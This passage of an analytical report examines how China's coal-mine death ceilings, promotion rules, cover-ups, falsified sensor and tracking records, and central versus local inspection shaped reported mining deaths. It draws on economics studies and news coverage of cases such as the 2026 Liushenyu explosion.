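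They also question whether Beijing would have minded, since a central government chiefly concerned with preventing unrest might be satisfied with figures that fell every year, whether or not they were accurate. Li and Taylor similarly doubt whether Beijing put safety first.

### What the promotion rules added

If the ceilings work through officials' careers, they should work better where a breach keeps local officials from being promoted. Provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules in different years, so Fisman and Wang could compare the same province before and after adoption. They used the 15 provinces that adopted a rule during the period and controlled for province, year, kind of accident, and how fully each province met its growth target.

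Provinces with the rule were about 10 percentage points less likely to exceed a ceiling. Without it, provinces exceeded their ceilings 19 per cent of the time, so the rule roughly halved the risk of a breach. The estimate is shaky, however, because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning chance alone would produce an effect this large almost one time in ten. Without adjusting for growth, it just misses that level, and in a simpler comparison of all the provinces the effect shrinks to 5 points and could easily be chance.

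Fewer breaches do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Fisman and Wang found that the rules had no significant effect on the ratio of deaths to the ceiling. The rules mainly reduced the number of provinces that exceeded their ceilings, and provinces that met their ceilings had nearly the same results with or without a rule. This is what one would expect from a bar on promotion. If the ceiling is 100, an official who reduces reported deaths from 103 to 100 escapes the penalty, while one who reduces them from 90 to 80 gains nothing. The first official could reach the ceiling either by preventing three deaths or by reclassifying them.

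The rules may even have made false reporting easier. Provincial officials need city officials' cooperation to falsify the total, and city officials with nothing at stake have little reason to help. Fisman and Wang suggest that the two groups could collude more readily once both wanted a low figure.

Provinces that met their growth targets also tended to stay under their death ceilings. This is surprising if safety and growth compete for officials' attention. Perhaps some provinces are better run, or perhaps officials who manipulate growth figures also manipulate death figures.

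### How one year's deaths set the next ceiling

A province willing to falsify its total could report 70 deaths instead of 100, yet most provinces reported totals fairly close to their limits. On average, a province's overall deaths in a year came to 94 per cent of its limit. One reason may be that a suspiciously low figure invites an audit. Another is how Beijing set the next year's limit.

Fisman and Wang found that each new ceiling followed the deaths reported the year before, and that the old ceiling hardly mattered once they took those deaths into account. On their estimates, a province that reported 80 deaths instead of 100 could expect its next ceiling to be about 12 per cent lower. Economists call this a ratchet effect. It weakens the incentive to do much better than required, because a very good year leads to a lower ceiling the next. The same relationship held for provinces that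 had broken their ceilings, so more deaths one year meant a looser limit the next, which softened the penalty for a bad year.

In principle, then, a province with few deaths had a reason to inflate its figure. Fisman and Wang looked for signs of this in the broad category covering manufacturing, commerce and non-coal mining, for which they had data back to 1993. If officials had been adding deaths to protect future ceilings, very large yearly drops in reported deaths should have become rarer after 2004. These drops were just as common as before.

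### Competition between city leaders

Officials also worry about how they compare with their rivals. In 2010 the safety chief of Sichuan province spoke of an "unfolding competition on workplace safety", after Shanxi's mass closures had left Sichuan with the most small mines in the country. Within a province, city leaders compete for the same higher posts, and the provincial leadership ranks them against one another. Shi and Xi studied whether this rivalry affected deaths in coal mines. They used quarterly data from 2001 to 2011 for 163 coal-producing cities, which produced more than 97 per cent of China's coal in 2010.

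Shi and Xi used provincial borders to test whether city leaders respond to their rivals. If they do, deaths in a city should move with deaths in other cities of the same province, but have little relation to deaths in equally near cities across the border. The data fit this pattern. When average deaths in a province's other coal cities were 10 per cent higher, a city's own deaths were nearly 4 per cent higher in the same quarter. The link with cities within 250 kilometres but in other provinces was about a tenth as strong and could have been chance. The link within provinces was strongest between cities of similar wealth, whose leaders are likely to be the closest rivals. It also became stronger after 2005, when Beijing toughened its sanctions on officials, and as each national Party Congress approached.

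Cities in the same province also share a provincial government, and a crackdown ordered after a disaster would lower deaths in all of them at once. Shi and Xi therefore control for provincial trends and new provincial safety decrees. With a stricter control, for everything that affected a whole province in a given quarter, the link survives in one of their two methods. In the other, it shrinks almost to nothing and the estimate becomes too imprecise to be useful. Competition can also weaken safety efforts, because city leaders who only want to keep up with their rivals can relax when the rivals' records get worse. The findings are therefore better evidence of competition than of lives saved.

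Shi and Xi argue that false reporting does not explain their results, partly because the link remains when they leave out the fourth quarter, where Fisman and Wang found the manipulation. This check is weaker for coal than for any other industry, because coal's figures already had a break by September. A better argument is that the link was no stronger in cities far from the provincial capital, where supervision is harder and false reporting presumably easier.

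Rivalry may also discourage lying, if officials can see one another's accidents. Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, tested this idea on 13,350 reports of fatal accidents from mid-2000 to the end of 2005. After 2004, reported deaths fell by 33.8 per cent and reported accidents by 29.4 per cent in provinces that the study treats as affected by the new ceilings, relative to a control group of provinces. Road accidents, which happen in plain view, showed no clear fall. The decline came entirely from other sectors, mainly coal, where rival officials can't easily see what happened. Liu concludes that officials report honestly only where their peers can check on them.

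Safer mines could produce the same result. Beijing was closing small pits and strengthening its mine inspectorate in those years, which would reduce real deaths in mines but not on roads. When Liu used monthly instead of yearly figures, the overall effect of the ceilings almost disappeared. Road totals could also have been manipulated, given the seven-day rule and the break that Fisman and Wang found in them.

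### The tenth death

Officials had reason to care about the size of each accident as well as the annual totals. The governor of Shanxi had to step down after a disaster in 2008 that killed 277 people. In smaller accidents, a tenth death brought the accident under the separate ceiling for the worst accidents, and under regulations issued in 2007 it also moves the investigation from the city government to the province. A local official would therefore much prefer nine deaths to ten, and if managers and officials act on that preference, accidents should cluster at nine deaths.

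One example is from around 2004, when a steel cable came loose from a coal carrier taking miners through the main entrance of a state-owned mine in Jiangxi province. The manager said that nine of the ten workers on board had died. International Coal News' *Coal death cover-up* reported that ten of the 11 on board had in fact died. The mine suspended the manager, whose motive the report does not give.

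Individual cases like this can't establish that accidents cluster at nine deaths, and they are much weaker evidence than the hundreds of annual totals behind the finding at the ceilings. Liu's data allow a check at a lower threshold, three deaths, at which an accident is classed as severe. If officials had been trimming death counts from three to two, accidents with two deaths should have become more common after 2004. Liu estimates that accidents with two deaths and accidents with three both became rarer, although in the most demanding version of the estimates the fall in two-death accidents could be due to chance. This doesn't suggest a general habit of keeping accidents just under a threshold, but it doesn't rule out trimming at ten, where the consequences for officials are more serious.

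### Ceilings without published figures

By the end of 2012 the safety agency had stopped publishing provincial death counts and ceilings. It did not collect the figures for the third quarter of that year because of the Party Congress. But Fisman and Wang wrote in January 2017 that the system of ceilings was still in place.

Numerical targets also remained after the agency was absorbed into the Ministry of Emergency Management. The national work-safety plan for 2021 to 2025 called for a 15 per cent cut in accidental deaths. That national goal is less demanding than a yearly limit on each type of accident in each province, and without provincial figures outsiders can't tell how much of the older system remains. They also can't repeat Fisman and Wang's test for 2022 and 2023, when coal deaths were rising and officials had the most to gain from a lower death count.

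## False records and hidden workings

A province's death toll starts with reports from mines, which people can falsify long before the governor's office adds them up. Mine operators hide accidents, workers and whole sections of tunnel, mostly because accurate records would stop production. Testing firms certify equipment they have never examined. County officials change the information they pass up, and death ceilings give them a motive to do so.

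### The cover-ups that came to light

Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, collected 180 cases in which someone had hidden a Chinese coal-mining accident or understated its deaths. They searched the investigation reports of the national coal-safety agency and its provincial bureaus, the Supreme People's Court's online judgment database, and an archive of Chinese news articles. They checked each case by hand and found 70 in at least two of these sources. The accidents killed 1,053 people and happened in 26 of China's 34 provincial-level regions.

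In 153 cases the people responsible tried to hide the whole accident. In the other 27 they admitted the accident but underreported the deaths. Their choice seems to have depended on the number of deaths, since the accidents they tried to hide entirely killed 4.5 people on average and those they understated killed 13.3. An explosion that kills a dozen miners is harder to conceal than an accident that kills two, because it brings relatives and rescuers to the mine.

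All 27 false tolls put the accident in a lower official class, 25 of them by one class and two by two. The classes begin at three, ten and 30 deaths, and they determine which level of government investigates and how heavy the fines can be. When an explosion killed 36 workers at the state-owned Babao mine in Jilin province in March 2013, the first report gave 29 deaths, one short of the 30 that would require a State Council investigation. After a gas explosion in Lianyuan, Hunan, in 2017, the reported toll was nine and the true toll ten. Together, the 27 cases are stronger evidence of undercounting to stay below a class threshold than any single case, but they can't show how common the practice is, because that would require knowing how many accidents with nine reported deaths really had nine.

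Small mines, with a capacity below 300,000 tonnes a year, accounted for 129 of the 180 cover-ups, and mines above 900,000 tonnes accounted for 35. More than two-thirds of the cover-ups happened at mines that held all six required licences, even though Yang and colleagues counted a mine as illegal if a single licence had lapsed. They reasonably conclude that closing small and unlicensed pits won't end concealment. But the figures can't show that small mines are more prone to it. For much of the period, most of China's mines were small and had a large share of its accidents, so they would dominate the sample even if managers everywhere were equally dishonest.

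Local officials took part in 30 of the cases, which makes them examples of collusion. Their involvement rose with the toll:

| Deaths in the accident | Cases | Cases involving local officials |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | 74 | 5 (7 per cent) |
| 3 to 9 | 74 | 12 (16 per cent) |
| 10 to 29 | 27 | 9 (33 per cent) |
| 30 or more | 5 | 4 (80 per cent) |

After an explosion killed 36 miners at the Jiajiabao mine in Shanxi in 2005, the owner moved 17 of the bodies to Inner Mongolia and hid them there. The director of the coal bureau, the mine's chief engineer and the deputy head of the mine rescue team planned the move, and the county's deputy Party secretary and deputy head approved it. In 2008, a blast killed 35 people at the Lijiawa mine in Hebei. Mine officials kept it secret for 85 days by destroying evidence and paying journalists 2.6 million yuan. Larger accidents threaten more careers,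 which may be why more officials help to hide them. But investigators also dig deeper after a large accident, and may simply find more of the officials involved.

Victims' families often took part too, for money. In 2012 the national standard for compensation was about 620,000 yuan per death, and families in the sample generally received two to three times that. When three miners died at the Baiyun mine in Hunan in September 2013, the owner offered 1.3 million yuan for each, with a million paid at once, 200,000 after a month of silence and the last 100,000 after five months. The families agreed, and declared that the men had died of a stomach disease. The owner was willing to pay about two million yuan more than the standard to hide the three deaths, presumably because exposure would have cost him more. Investigation reports often list the cost of suspended production as a reason for concealment,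 along with the approach of a Party meeting or another sensitive political event.

Such payments have encouraged murder. Yang and colleagues cite at least 144 cases, reported in the press over two decades, in which miners killed a co-worker and staged an accident to extort money from the owner.

### Penalties, and the cover-ups nobody found

Only 27 per cent of the cover-ups came to light within two days, when trapped miners might still have been alive. Five per cent lasted more than a year. The deaths of 24 people at the Rongningfeng mine in Henan in December 2009 stayed secret for over three years.

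Yang and colleagues examined the penalties in the 80 cases that had an official investigation report. Authorities fined the company in 84 per cent of cases, fined individuals in 74 per cent and handed suspects to the judicial authorities in 61 per cent, but closed the mine or suspended its work in only 11 per cent. Yang and colleagues call this treatment lenient and write that the more severe penalties are rarely imposed. Their figures support this for closure, which mine owners probably fear most, but not for prosecution, which at least began in three cases out of five. However, a referral doesn't always lead to a conviction, and the law caps the sentence for failing to report an accident at three years in prison, or seven in extreme cases.

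Courts can be much harsher when other crimes are involved. In October 2026 a Shanxi court sentenced 41 people over iron mines in Daixian county, where 48 accidents killed 54 people between 2006 and 2022, as China Daily's *Shanxi court sentences 41 people over fatal mine accidents* (2026) reports. Contractors hid some of the accidents from the authorities, which delayed the rescues, and seven defendants were guilty of failing to report. The court gave one of the two main investors seven years for his responsibility for the accidents and 11 for bribing officials, combined into a 16-year sentence. The mines had merged under a single licence during a consolidation campaign in 2011, but the two investors kept running their areas separately.

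The main weakness of the sample is that all 180 cases are cover-ups that failed. Nobody knows how many succeeded, so the sample can't show the rate of concealment. It can't show a trend either. Most cases date from after 2010, but court judgments were only available from 2013, and Yang and colleagues left out many older cases because the news reports lacked detail. The national agency had reported 89 concealed accidents for 2006 alone, about half as many as in the whole sample.

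Yang and colleagues go further and argue that their findings cast doubt on China's claim to have made its mines much safer. The cases do show that official totals are incomplete, but they are better evidence of how people hide deaths than of how many they hide. Even if officials had counted none of the 1,053 deaths in the sample, those deaths would equal less than a fifth of the toll for 2004 alone, far too few to explain the long decline.

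### The Liushenyu explosion

Judging by its paperwork, the Liushenyu mine, where gas exploded on 22 May 2026, looked like a success of China's mine reforms. Shanxi had approved it in 2009 as a merged mine with a capacity of 1.2 million tonnes a year, the minimum that Beijing later set for new mines in the province. The private Shanxi Tongzhou Coal Coking Group controlled it. The mine had a high gas content and explosive coal dust, and the national regulator put it on a list of mines with severe hazards in 2024. In January 2026 the province placed it in the second of its four safety grades. These details come from an investigation that Xinhua published four days after the blast and reprinted in *山西又一干部涉82死矿难被查* (2026).

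The explosion happened at 7.29 in the evening. A board at the entrance showed 124 people underground. At about half past one the next morning, rescuers noticed that some miners coming up were not on the company's list, and it emerged that 247 people had been below. Yicai reported 90 deaths on the afternoon of 23 May, but that night officials lowered the toll to 82, with two people missing. The county head blamed disorder at the site and the company's poor count of its own workers. In early July the count was still 82 dead, two missing and 128 injured, according to China Newsweek's *涉留神峪煤矿事故，国家矿山安全监察局山西局2人被查* (2026). It was China's deadliest mining accident since an explosion at the Xinxing mine killed 108 people in 2009.

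The company kept two sets of drawings, which miners call "yin-yang drawings". One showed the real tunnels and the other was for inspectors. It also ran two monitoring systems. The diagrams on display near the entrance and in the control room left out the hidden working faces, where crews cut coal that never appeared in the production figures or tax returns. The company hid these areas behind doors made of wire mesh and woven sacks, sprayed with mortar to look like the tunnel wall. When inspectors came, a lookout at the entrance warned the workers inside, who shut the door and smeared it with coal dust.

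Chen and Woo of Reuters cite a state radio report that the mine deliberately avoided installing gas-monitoring equipment to escape supervision. In Caixin's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China’s Coal Sector* (2026), survivors say supervisors often ignored gas alarms and sometimes silenced them by covering the sensors. A mine that leaves a coal face off its map therefore also leaves the crew there out of its headcount, gas monitoring and evacuation plans.

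Much of the workforce came from outside crews, which the mine paid by the tonne of coal or the metre of tunnel. Several miners told Xinhua that the company took no interest in how the contractors managed them or whether they were safe. Caixin's *China Mine Blast Exposes Illegal Labor, Untaxed Coal Trade* (2026) describes many of the workers in the hidden areas as older men from poor parts of Gansu and Shaanxi who lacked the qualifications that legal mining jobs now require. The tracking system raises an alarm when a miner has been underground for more than eight hours, but a man without a locator card could work for 12 to 16 hours and earn more.

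News reports disagree about how many people had tracking cards. Sixth Tone's *82 Dead, 128 Injured in Shanxi Mine Explosion* (2026) reports that only 103 of the 247 were wearing them, while Caixin, citing state media, reports that 103 were not. Chen and Woo subtract the 124 people in the log from the 247 and suggest that 123 were untracked. Sixth Tone's version fits the log best. If 103 people had cards, then 21 of those in the log went down without one, which is easy to believe because a worker at the mine told Xinhua that almost nobody in his crew of 18 wore a card. If 144 people had cards, then the mine left at least 20 of them out of its log, which is harder to explain. In all three versions, the system could not track more than a hundred of the people underground.

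The company's drawings did not match the tunnels, so rescuers had to search every passage, which slowed the rescue. Liang Jianwei, a miner working three kilometres from the blast, told Chinese media that he received no order to leave until ten o'clock, about two and a half hours after the explosion. On his way out he passed unconscious colleagues. His emergency oxygen set, which should have lasted at least 30 minutes, ran out after seven or eight.

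Regulators found hidden faces at Liushenyu in 2025 and fined the company, which went on mining. It had received at least five penalties in five years, some for matters as small as work clothes without reflective strips. Safety supervisors whom the regulators had posted to the mine took no effective action either. The profits help to explain why the fines didn't stop the company. A Shanxi coal trader estimated for Caixin that the mine produced 3.6 million tonnes a year, three times its approved capacity. With an untaxed profit of about 300 yuan a tonne, the extra 2.4 million tonnes would have earned the owners around 700 million yuan a year. Even if this one trader's estimate is several times too high, an ordinary fine would have been small compared with the profit.

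A State Council investigation team led by the minister of emergency management held its first full meeting on 27 May, according to Beijing News' *国务院成立山西留神峪煤矿“5·22”特别重大瓦斯爆炸事故调查组* (2026). The team does not appear to have published its report by early December, so the cause of the ignition remains officially unexplained, and the account above relies on state media and survivors. By 19 July, investigators were also examining six people from the national regulator's own Shanxi bureau, according to Wu's *国家矿山安全监察局山西局已有6人被查，此前山西特别重大瓦斯爆炸事故致82人死亡* (2026).

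### How miners vanish from the tracking system

Liushenyu was an extreme case of a common practice. In a 2023 campaign, the national regulator cleared 510 hidden working faces, and coal companies' own declarations revealed such faces in 14 of the 24 coal-producing provinces, according to China Youth Daily's *务必确定他在哪* (2026). The count includes only faces that companies declared or inspectors found. Three years after the campaign, crews at Liushenyu were cutting coal behind false walls.

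China has required locator cards underground since 2007, and the newest systems can in theory locate a miner to within 30 centimetres. But the mine chooses and buys the system and supplies the drawings that engineers use to position the receivers, so a tunnel missing from the drawings is also missing from the on-screen map.

People can easily leave their cards elsewhere or give them to someone else. In 2024 inspectors in Hebei noticed that one worker's signal had not moved for four hours, and found that eight people had left their cards in a tunnel away from the work area to avoid an alarm that sounds when too many people are in one place. The regulator had limited the number of workers per shift in 2023, to reduce how many could die at once. One miner told China Youth Daily that his crew could not finish the work within the limit, so the foreman sent some men down with old lamps that contained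 no card. Guards at the entrance checked only that each man had a lamp. Another miner described managers who sent their cards down with someone else, because the rules require them to lead a certain number of shifts underground. Miners have their own reason to dislike the cards, since some companies use them to dock pay. A repairman complained that he finished his work in an hour or two but had to stay underground until he had logged six.

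Manufacturers have responded with software that flags two cards moving along the same path, and the regulator wants mines to check faces or irises at the entrance. These measures make it harder for one person to carry several cards, but they do little to stop the company that runs the entrance from letting in an unrecorded crew.

### Sensors and certificates in Liupanshui

On the evening of 9 May 2026, two weeks before the Liushenyu explosion, a methane sensor at the Yangjiazhai mine in Liupanshui, a coal city in Guizhou province, read 1.75 per cent, above the alarm level of 1 per cent. Central inspectors at the national regulator's Guizhou bureau saw the reading remotely and told the mine to evacuate. CCTV's *蒙蔽瓦斯探头 编造虚假报告 矿山致命隐患根源何在？* (2026) recounts what their investigation found.

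The area had four sensors, labelled T0 to T3, but only T3 raised the alarm. The mine manager on duty had told staff to move the others to protect the mine's earnings. They had put T1 under the outlet of a compressed-air pipe, where fresh air blew the gas away and the reading fell to nearly zero. T0 and T2 were also out of position. When the staff realised that T3 had detected the gas, they disconnected it. The gas was methane, carried out by water that rushed from an old cavity when the crew broke into it during unreported work. A geophysical survey could have found the water beforehand, but the mine had skipped it.

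Guizhou also posts local inspectors to its mines, and two from the district energy bureau were responsible for Yangjiazhai. They said they had noticed nothing unusual in the sensor data. A central inspector told CCTV that the anomaly was obvious, because methane normally falls slowly after a peak but this curve dropped straight to zero. Video footage available to the local inspectors showed that T1 was in the wrong place. They also missed that a chairlift had carried miners up and down the shaft for more than two months without a valid inspection report. The district bureau's deputy head blamed their skills, methods and attitude.

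The central inspectors had an advantage because an alarm went off in front of them, so the case doesn't show that distant inspectors see more than local ones. If the staff had moved T3 as well, the inspectors might have seen four normal readings. The mine had to stop work for five days and pay a fine of 1.65 million yuan, less than the estimated daily profit from hidden coal at Liushenyu. Two employees went to prison, one for seven months and the other for six. The authorities suspended or demoted the two local inspectors and others.

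Inspectors who rely on safety equipment also rely on the people who tested it. In May 2023, staff from the Guizhou bureau visited another Liupanshui mine, Tailin, after a gas alarm. They found a portable methane detector that gave a high reading above ground, although it had just come back from its regular test with a label showing that it had passed.

The inspectors traced the label to an unlicensed local instrument-testing firm. It had used the credentials of a company in Hunan, forged seals and signatures, and invented test results. Between 2021 and 2023 it issued more than 10,000 false reports to 37 of the city's 101 working coal mines. No regulator noticed for three years. Two people involved received prison sentences, one of two years and the other of five years and ten months, for crimes that included contract fraud and issuing false invoices.

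Most of the instruments covered by the 10,000 reports may have worked properly. The harm was that nobody could tell which ones did. The charge of contract fraud suggests that the mines may have been victims, but a mine that pays a tester has little reason to complain when everything passes. Experiments on paid auditors have measured this weakness.

### A two-hour correction in Huize

Officials sometimes falsify a record even when there is no mine operator to protect. At about 2.30 in the morning on 31 May 2026, a roadside slope collapsed on people illegally digging phosphate in Huize county, Yunnan. A second collapse buried others who had come to help, and five people died. The police received an emergency call at 2.58. The heads of the county's emergency-management and natural-resources departments agreed to record the accident as happening at 4.30, and the county government sent the false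 time to its superiors. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) reports the city investigators' findings.

The article gives no motive, but a likely one is the deadline for reporting accidents, which for a mine manager is one hour. Moving the recorded time of the collapse by two hours would make a late report look prompt. The collapse also came nine days after Liushenyu, when a slow response would have attracted unusual attention. The falsification failed because the police had their own record of the call. A deputy township head had led 18 inspections that year before the accident, and none had found any illegal mining. The circumstances partly excuse this, since the diggers worked at night in a remote area with lookouts and had started only an hour and a half before the slope gave way. But 18 inspections on file would have made the township look diligent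 to anyone who judged it by its paperwork.

### Whether automatic monitoring helps

The best evidence that machines can reduce false reporting comes from air pollution monitoring in China. Guojun He explains in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) that local governments used to report their own pollution levels against targets set by the central government. The central government suspected tampering and replaced self-reporting with automatic monitors. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues used the change to estimate how much pollution local governments had left out of their reports.

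Cities switched to automatic monitors on different days. Switching monitors does not make the air dirtier, so if the reported level jumps that day, the cause must be the measuring or the reporting. Greenstone and colleagues ran 654 regression discontinuity designs, which compare values just before and just after such a change. Reported concentrations of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. A city that had been reporting 80 micrograms per cubic metre would have begun to report 108 for the same air.

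The American Economic Association's summary gives the average rise in reported pollution as 28.2 micrograms, or roughly 30 per cent of the level after automation. Reported pollution rose in more than 70 per cent of the cities, and the rise was statistically significant on its own in 33, so misreporting was not confined to a few cities. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false figures had left them less protected than they wanted to be.

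A new instrument might read higher than an old one even if nobody had cheated. However, Greenstone and colleagues found two patterns that suggest cheating, or at least something more than a change of equipment. Under-reporting was greater in cities where the air had actually been dirtier, which had the most to hide. It was also greater in poorer cities, though these might have had worse manual equipment.

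Automated monitoring was introduced in coal mines with the same hope but has had more trouble there. A city's air monitor samples open air, so a second instrument nearby can check it. A methane sensor hangs in a tunnel that the mine operator controls, and an employee can defeat it with a compressed-air pipe. The operator also has a more urgent reason to falsify readings, because a high gas reading stops production within minutes, while a bad pollution reading counts against an official at the end of the year. Whole working areas can also lack sensors, as they did at Liushenyu. By early 2022 the national regulator had connected every operating coal mine to its monitoring system, but a connected mine can still send data from only some of its tunnels.

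The sensors are still useful. At Yangjiazhai, the spare sensor and the live data feed exposed the tampering within hours, and the recorded curves and video later proved it. To fool such a system, an operator has to make all its parts agree, so comparing records kept by different people helps. China Youth Daily points out that miners missing from the tracking system may still leave traces in a mine's other production data. A mine that digs three times its approved output has to ventilate the extra faces, power the machines and truck the coal away, and the electricity company's records should be much harder to falsify than a sensor's.

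Workers are another source of information that the operator can't fully control, since some of them have to build the fake doors. After the explosion, one Shanxi county offered up to two million yuan for information about a hidden face and up to 300,000 for reports of miners working without cards. Two million yuan is a fortune for a miner on piece rates, but it is about what Liushenyu's owners would have made from their hidden coal in a day.

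## Central and local inspectors

In May 2026 central inspectors evacuated the Yangjiazhai mine because of sensor data in which two local inspectors had noticed nothing unusual. China's 2000 reform assumed that central inspectors would typically catch what local ones missed, because an inspector paid by Beijing has less reason to ignore hazards than one whose county depends on the mine for income. Economists have since found considerable support for this assumption. But central inspectors can fail too, and by July 2026 several were under investigation in Shanxi.

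### When looking away pays

*Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie 2011), an early draft of a study published in 2017, models the choice a local regulator faces. A mine can dig coal safely, or it can dig more cheaply and risk a fatal accident. The central government can't tell which method the mine is using. The local government can, and the mine needs its permission to use the dangerous method, so the mine has a reason to offer a bribe. If an accident happens and comes to light, the mine pays a fine and the local official's career ends.

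In simplified form, the official gains by tolerating the danger when

*bribe + value of the extra coal to the official > chance of an accident × chance of detection × value of the official's career*

The extra coal is worth something to the official because it brings in tax revenue, which means more power.

Suppose a mine offers 200,000 yuan a year for permission to skip its gas drainage, and the official values the extra tax revenue at another 100,000. Without drainage, the mine has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal accident each year. Half of all accidents come to light, and the official's career is worth 5 million yuan. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 million, or 250,000 yuan a year, and the gain is 300,000, so the official takes the bribe. A small change in the circumstances reverses the decision:

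| Situation | Gain (yuan) | Expected loss (yuan) | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government keeps the tax | 300,000 | 250,000 | Tolerates the danger |
| Beijing takes the tax | 200,000 | 250,000 | Refuses |
| Local government keeps the tax, but the press exposes 80 per cent of accidents | 300,000 | 400,000 | Refuses |
| Local government keeps the tax, but 60,000 of the bribe goes on arranging the deal | 240,000 | 250,000 | Refuses |

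In Jia and Nie's model, centralization means that the local government keeps a smaller share of the tax. An inspector paid by Beijing has no stake in the county's revenue. Because bribery is illegal, both sides need partners they can trust, and Jia and Nie assume that officials find them more easily in their native province.

The model also implies that officials ask for smaller bribes when their local government keeps more of the tax on coal. If the tax is 20 per cent and the local government keeps none of it, an official does best by demanding half of the mine's after-tax revenue. If the local government keeps all of it, the official does best by demanding three-eighths, because a larger bribe would lead the mine to dig less coal and pay less tax. Small bribes are therefore not evidence that a county's mines are safe.

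The size of the bribe a mine can offer depends on its profits. In Nandan county, Guangxi, flooding killed 81 miners in July 2001 and local officials helped the owner to hide it. The county head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years. One per cent of what Liushenyu's hidden coal may have earned in a year is worth more than the official's whole career in the example. An official who cared only about money and didn't expect to go to prison would accept a bribe of that size even if detection were certain.

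### Three years of provincial control

Until 1998 the Ministry of Coal Industry ran China's key state mines, the 94 large mines that produced nearly half of the country's coal. The mines were losing money, and in March of that year the central government handed them to the provinces, hoping to make them profitable. The provinces received the mines' taxes and took over safety supervision. The central government took back supervision in February 2001, according to Jia and Nie, while the provinces kept the mines.

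Jia and Nie compared death rates at these mines in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. In the draft, provincial control raised the death rate by about half of the period average of 2.5 deaths per million tonnes. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), also found higher death rates under decentralization, with a larger increase where collusion was easier to arrange. Its abstract is more cautious than the draft and calls the link with decentralization a correlation. This caution is sensible because coal was in surplus in the late 1990s, and mines losing money might have cut safety spending under any government.

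The differences between provinces are more convincing. Each province has a vice-governor responsible for safety, and Jia and Nie traced the careers of all 71 people who held the post in those years. About 43 per cent were natives of the province they served. They estimate in their draft that, during the three years of provincial control, the death rate was about 4 per million tonnes higher where the vice-governor was a native, a gap roughly equal to the average of 3.3 for those years. A slump in coal can't easily explain this gap, since it would have hurt provinces with native and non-native vice-governors alike.

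The timing also fits. Having a native vice-governor made a significant difference in each of the three years of provincial control, but not before 1998 or from 2001 on. This is the best evidence for central inspection in particular, because the provinces still ran the mines after 2001 and only supervision had moved to the central government.

Death rates are erratic in provinces that dig little coal, and Zhejiang's rate for 1998 was so high that Jia and Nie repeated the test without it. They found the same pattern. They also tested the number of deaths instead of the rate and found about 27 more deaths a year under a native vice-governor, against an average of 30. False reporting probably doesn't explain the result, since a province in charge of its own mines could hide deaths more easily and would then have looked safer. The main statistical weakness is the small number of provinces. When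 Jia and Nie allowed for errors that persist within a province, their main results were significant only at about the 10 per cent level.

The evidence on the press is weaker. In the draft, provinces that published more newspapers per person had lower death rates. The estimated effect is implausibly large, since a typical difference in newspaper numbers went with 3 fewer deaths per million tonnes, more than the average death rate over the whole period. Provinces with more newspapers probably differed in other ways too, and the link was no longer significant when Jia and Nie compared each vice-governor only with his or her own record. China's newspapers belong to the state, so any real effect would probably come from Beijing learning what local officials had kept from it.

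### Former mayors in the boardroom

Companies can also gain influence over inspectors by hiring people who used to outrank them. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied 276 listed Chinese companies in mining, metals, oil, chemicals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a post of at least that rank in provincial or central government. More than 90 per cent of these executives came from city governments.

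Connected companies had 8.4 deaths a year per 100,000 employees, and unconnected ones had 2.4. Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned. After adjusting for such differences, Fisman and Wang still found that connected companies had a death rate two to three times as high. Individual companies also had more deaths in years with a connected executive than in years without one.

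Fisman and Wang's explanation is that connections kept inspectors away. In years without deaths, the press reported fewer major safety violations at connected companies than at unconnected ones. In years with a fatal accident, the rates were the same. The reports came from a newspaper archive, so connected companies may simply have been better at keeping their violations out of the papers. But share prices suggest that connections had been saving these companies money. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, shares in connected companies fell by as much as 9 per cent relative to those of unconnected ones. In the following year, the connected companies' extra profits disappeared, and companies that had had deaths became less likely to employ a connected executive.

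The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces with a "no safety, no promotion" rule. Death rates fell after provinces adopted the rule, mainly at connected companies. This fits the model, since the rule makes tolerating danger more damaging to an official's career. However, provinces chose whether to adopt it, and Fisman and Wang call the result suggestive. Some of the fall could also come from false reporting, which the death ceilings encouraged. Pollution fines at connected companies fell after the rules took effect, and Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies began using their influence to avoid environmental enforcement instead.

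The gap between connected and unconnected companies was smallest in coal mining. Fisman and Wang suggest that isolated mines can hide deaths more easily. Another possible reason is that coal had its own central inspectors, and a former mayor would never have been in charge of them.

### What a small inspectorate can cover

In 2019 China had 2,762 central coal inspectors for about 5,300 mines. If half of them went underground in teams of four, each team would be responsible for about 15 mines. If each visit took a week, including travel and paperwork, a team could visit each of its mines about three times a year. American law requires at least four full inspections a year at underground mines. China has closed many mines since 2019, but the national agency has also taken on non-coal mines.

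For most of the year, then, the only inspectors near a mine are local ones. They can undermine a central inspection by phoning the operator beforehand. According to Caixin, some operators learn of inspections in advance and seal off their illegal sections until the inspectors leave. A warning takes almost no effort and leaves little evidence, so it is probably the easiest favour to sell. Remote monitoring avoids the problem of advance notice, but only in tunnels that have sensors.

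### The investigations after Liushenyu

After the Liushenyu explosion, investigators took six weeks to get from the county government to the head of the national agency's Shanxi bureau:

| Announced in 2026 | Official | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Zhao Yongjin, Party secretary | Qinyuan county |
| 7 June | Sun Xiaoye, head of the emergency bureau, and two enforcement officers | Qinyuan county |
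| 10 June | Zhang Heping, deputy director of emergency management | Shanxi province |
| 22 June | Geng Qinglu, mid-ranking official | National agency's Shanxi bureau |
| 4 July | Hu Huisong and Yu Zhangqing, safety officials | National agency's Shanxi bureau |
| 13 July | Hu Haijun, director and Party chief | National agency's Shanxi bureau |

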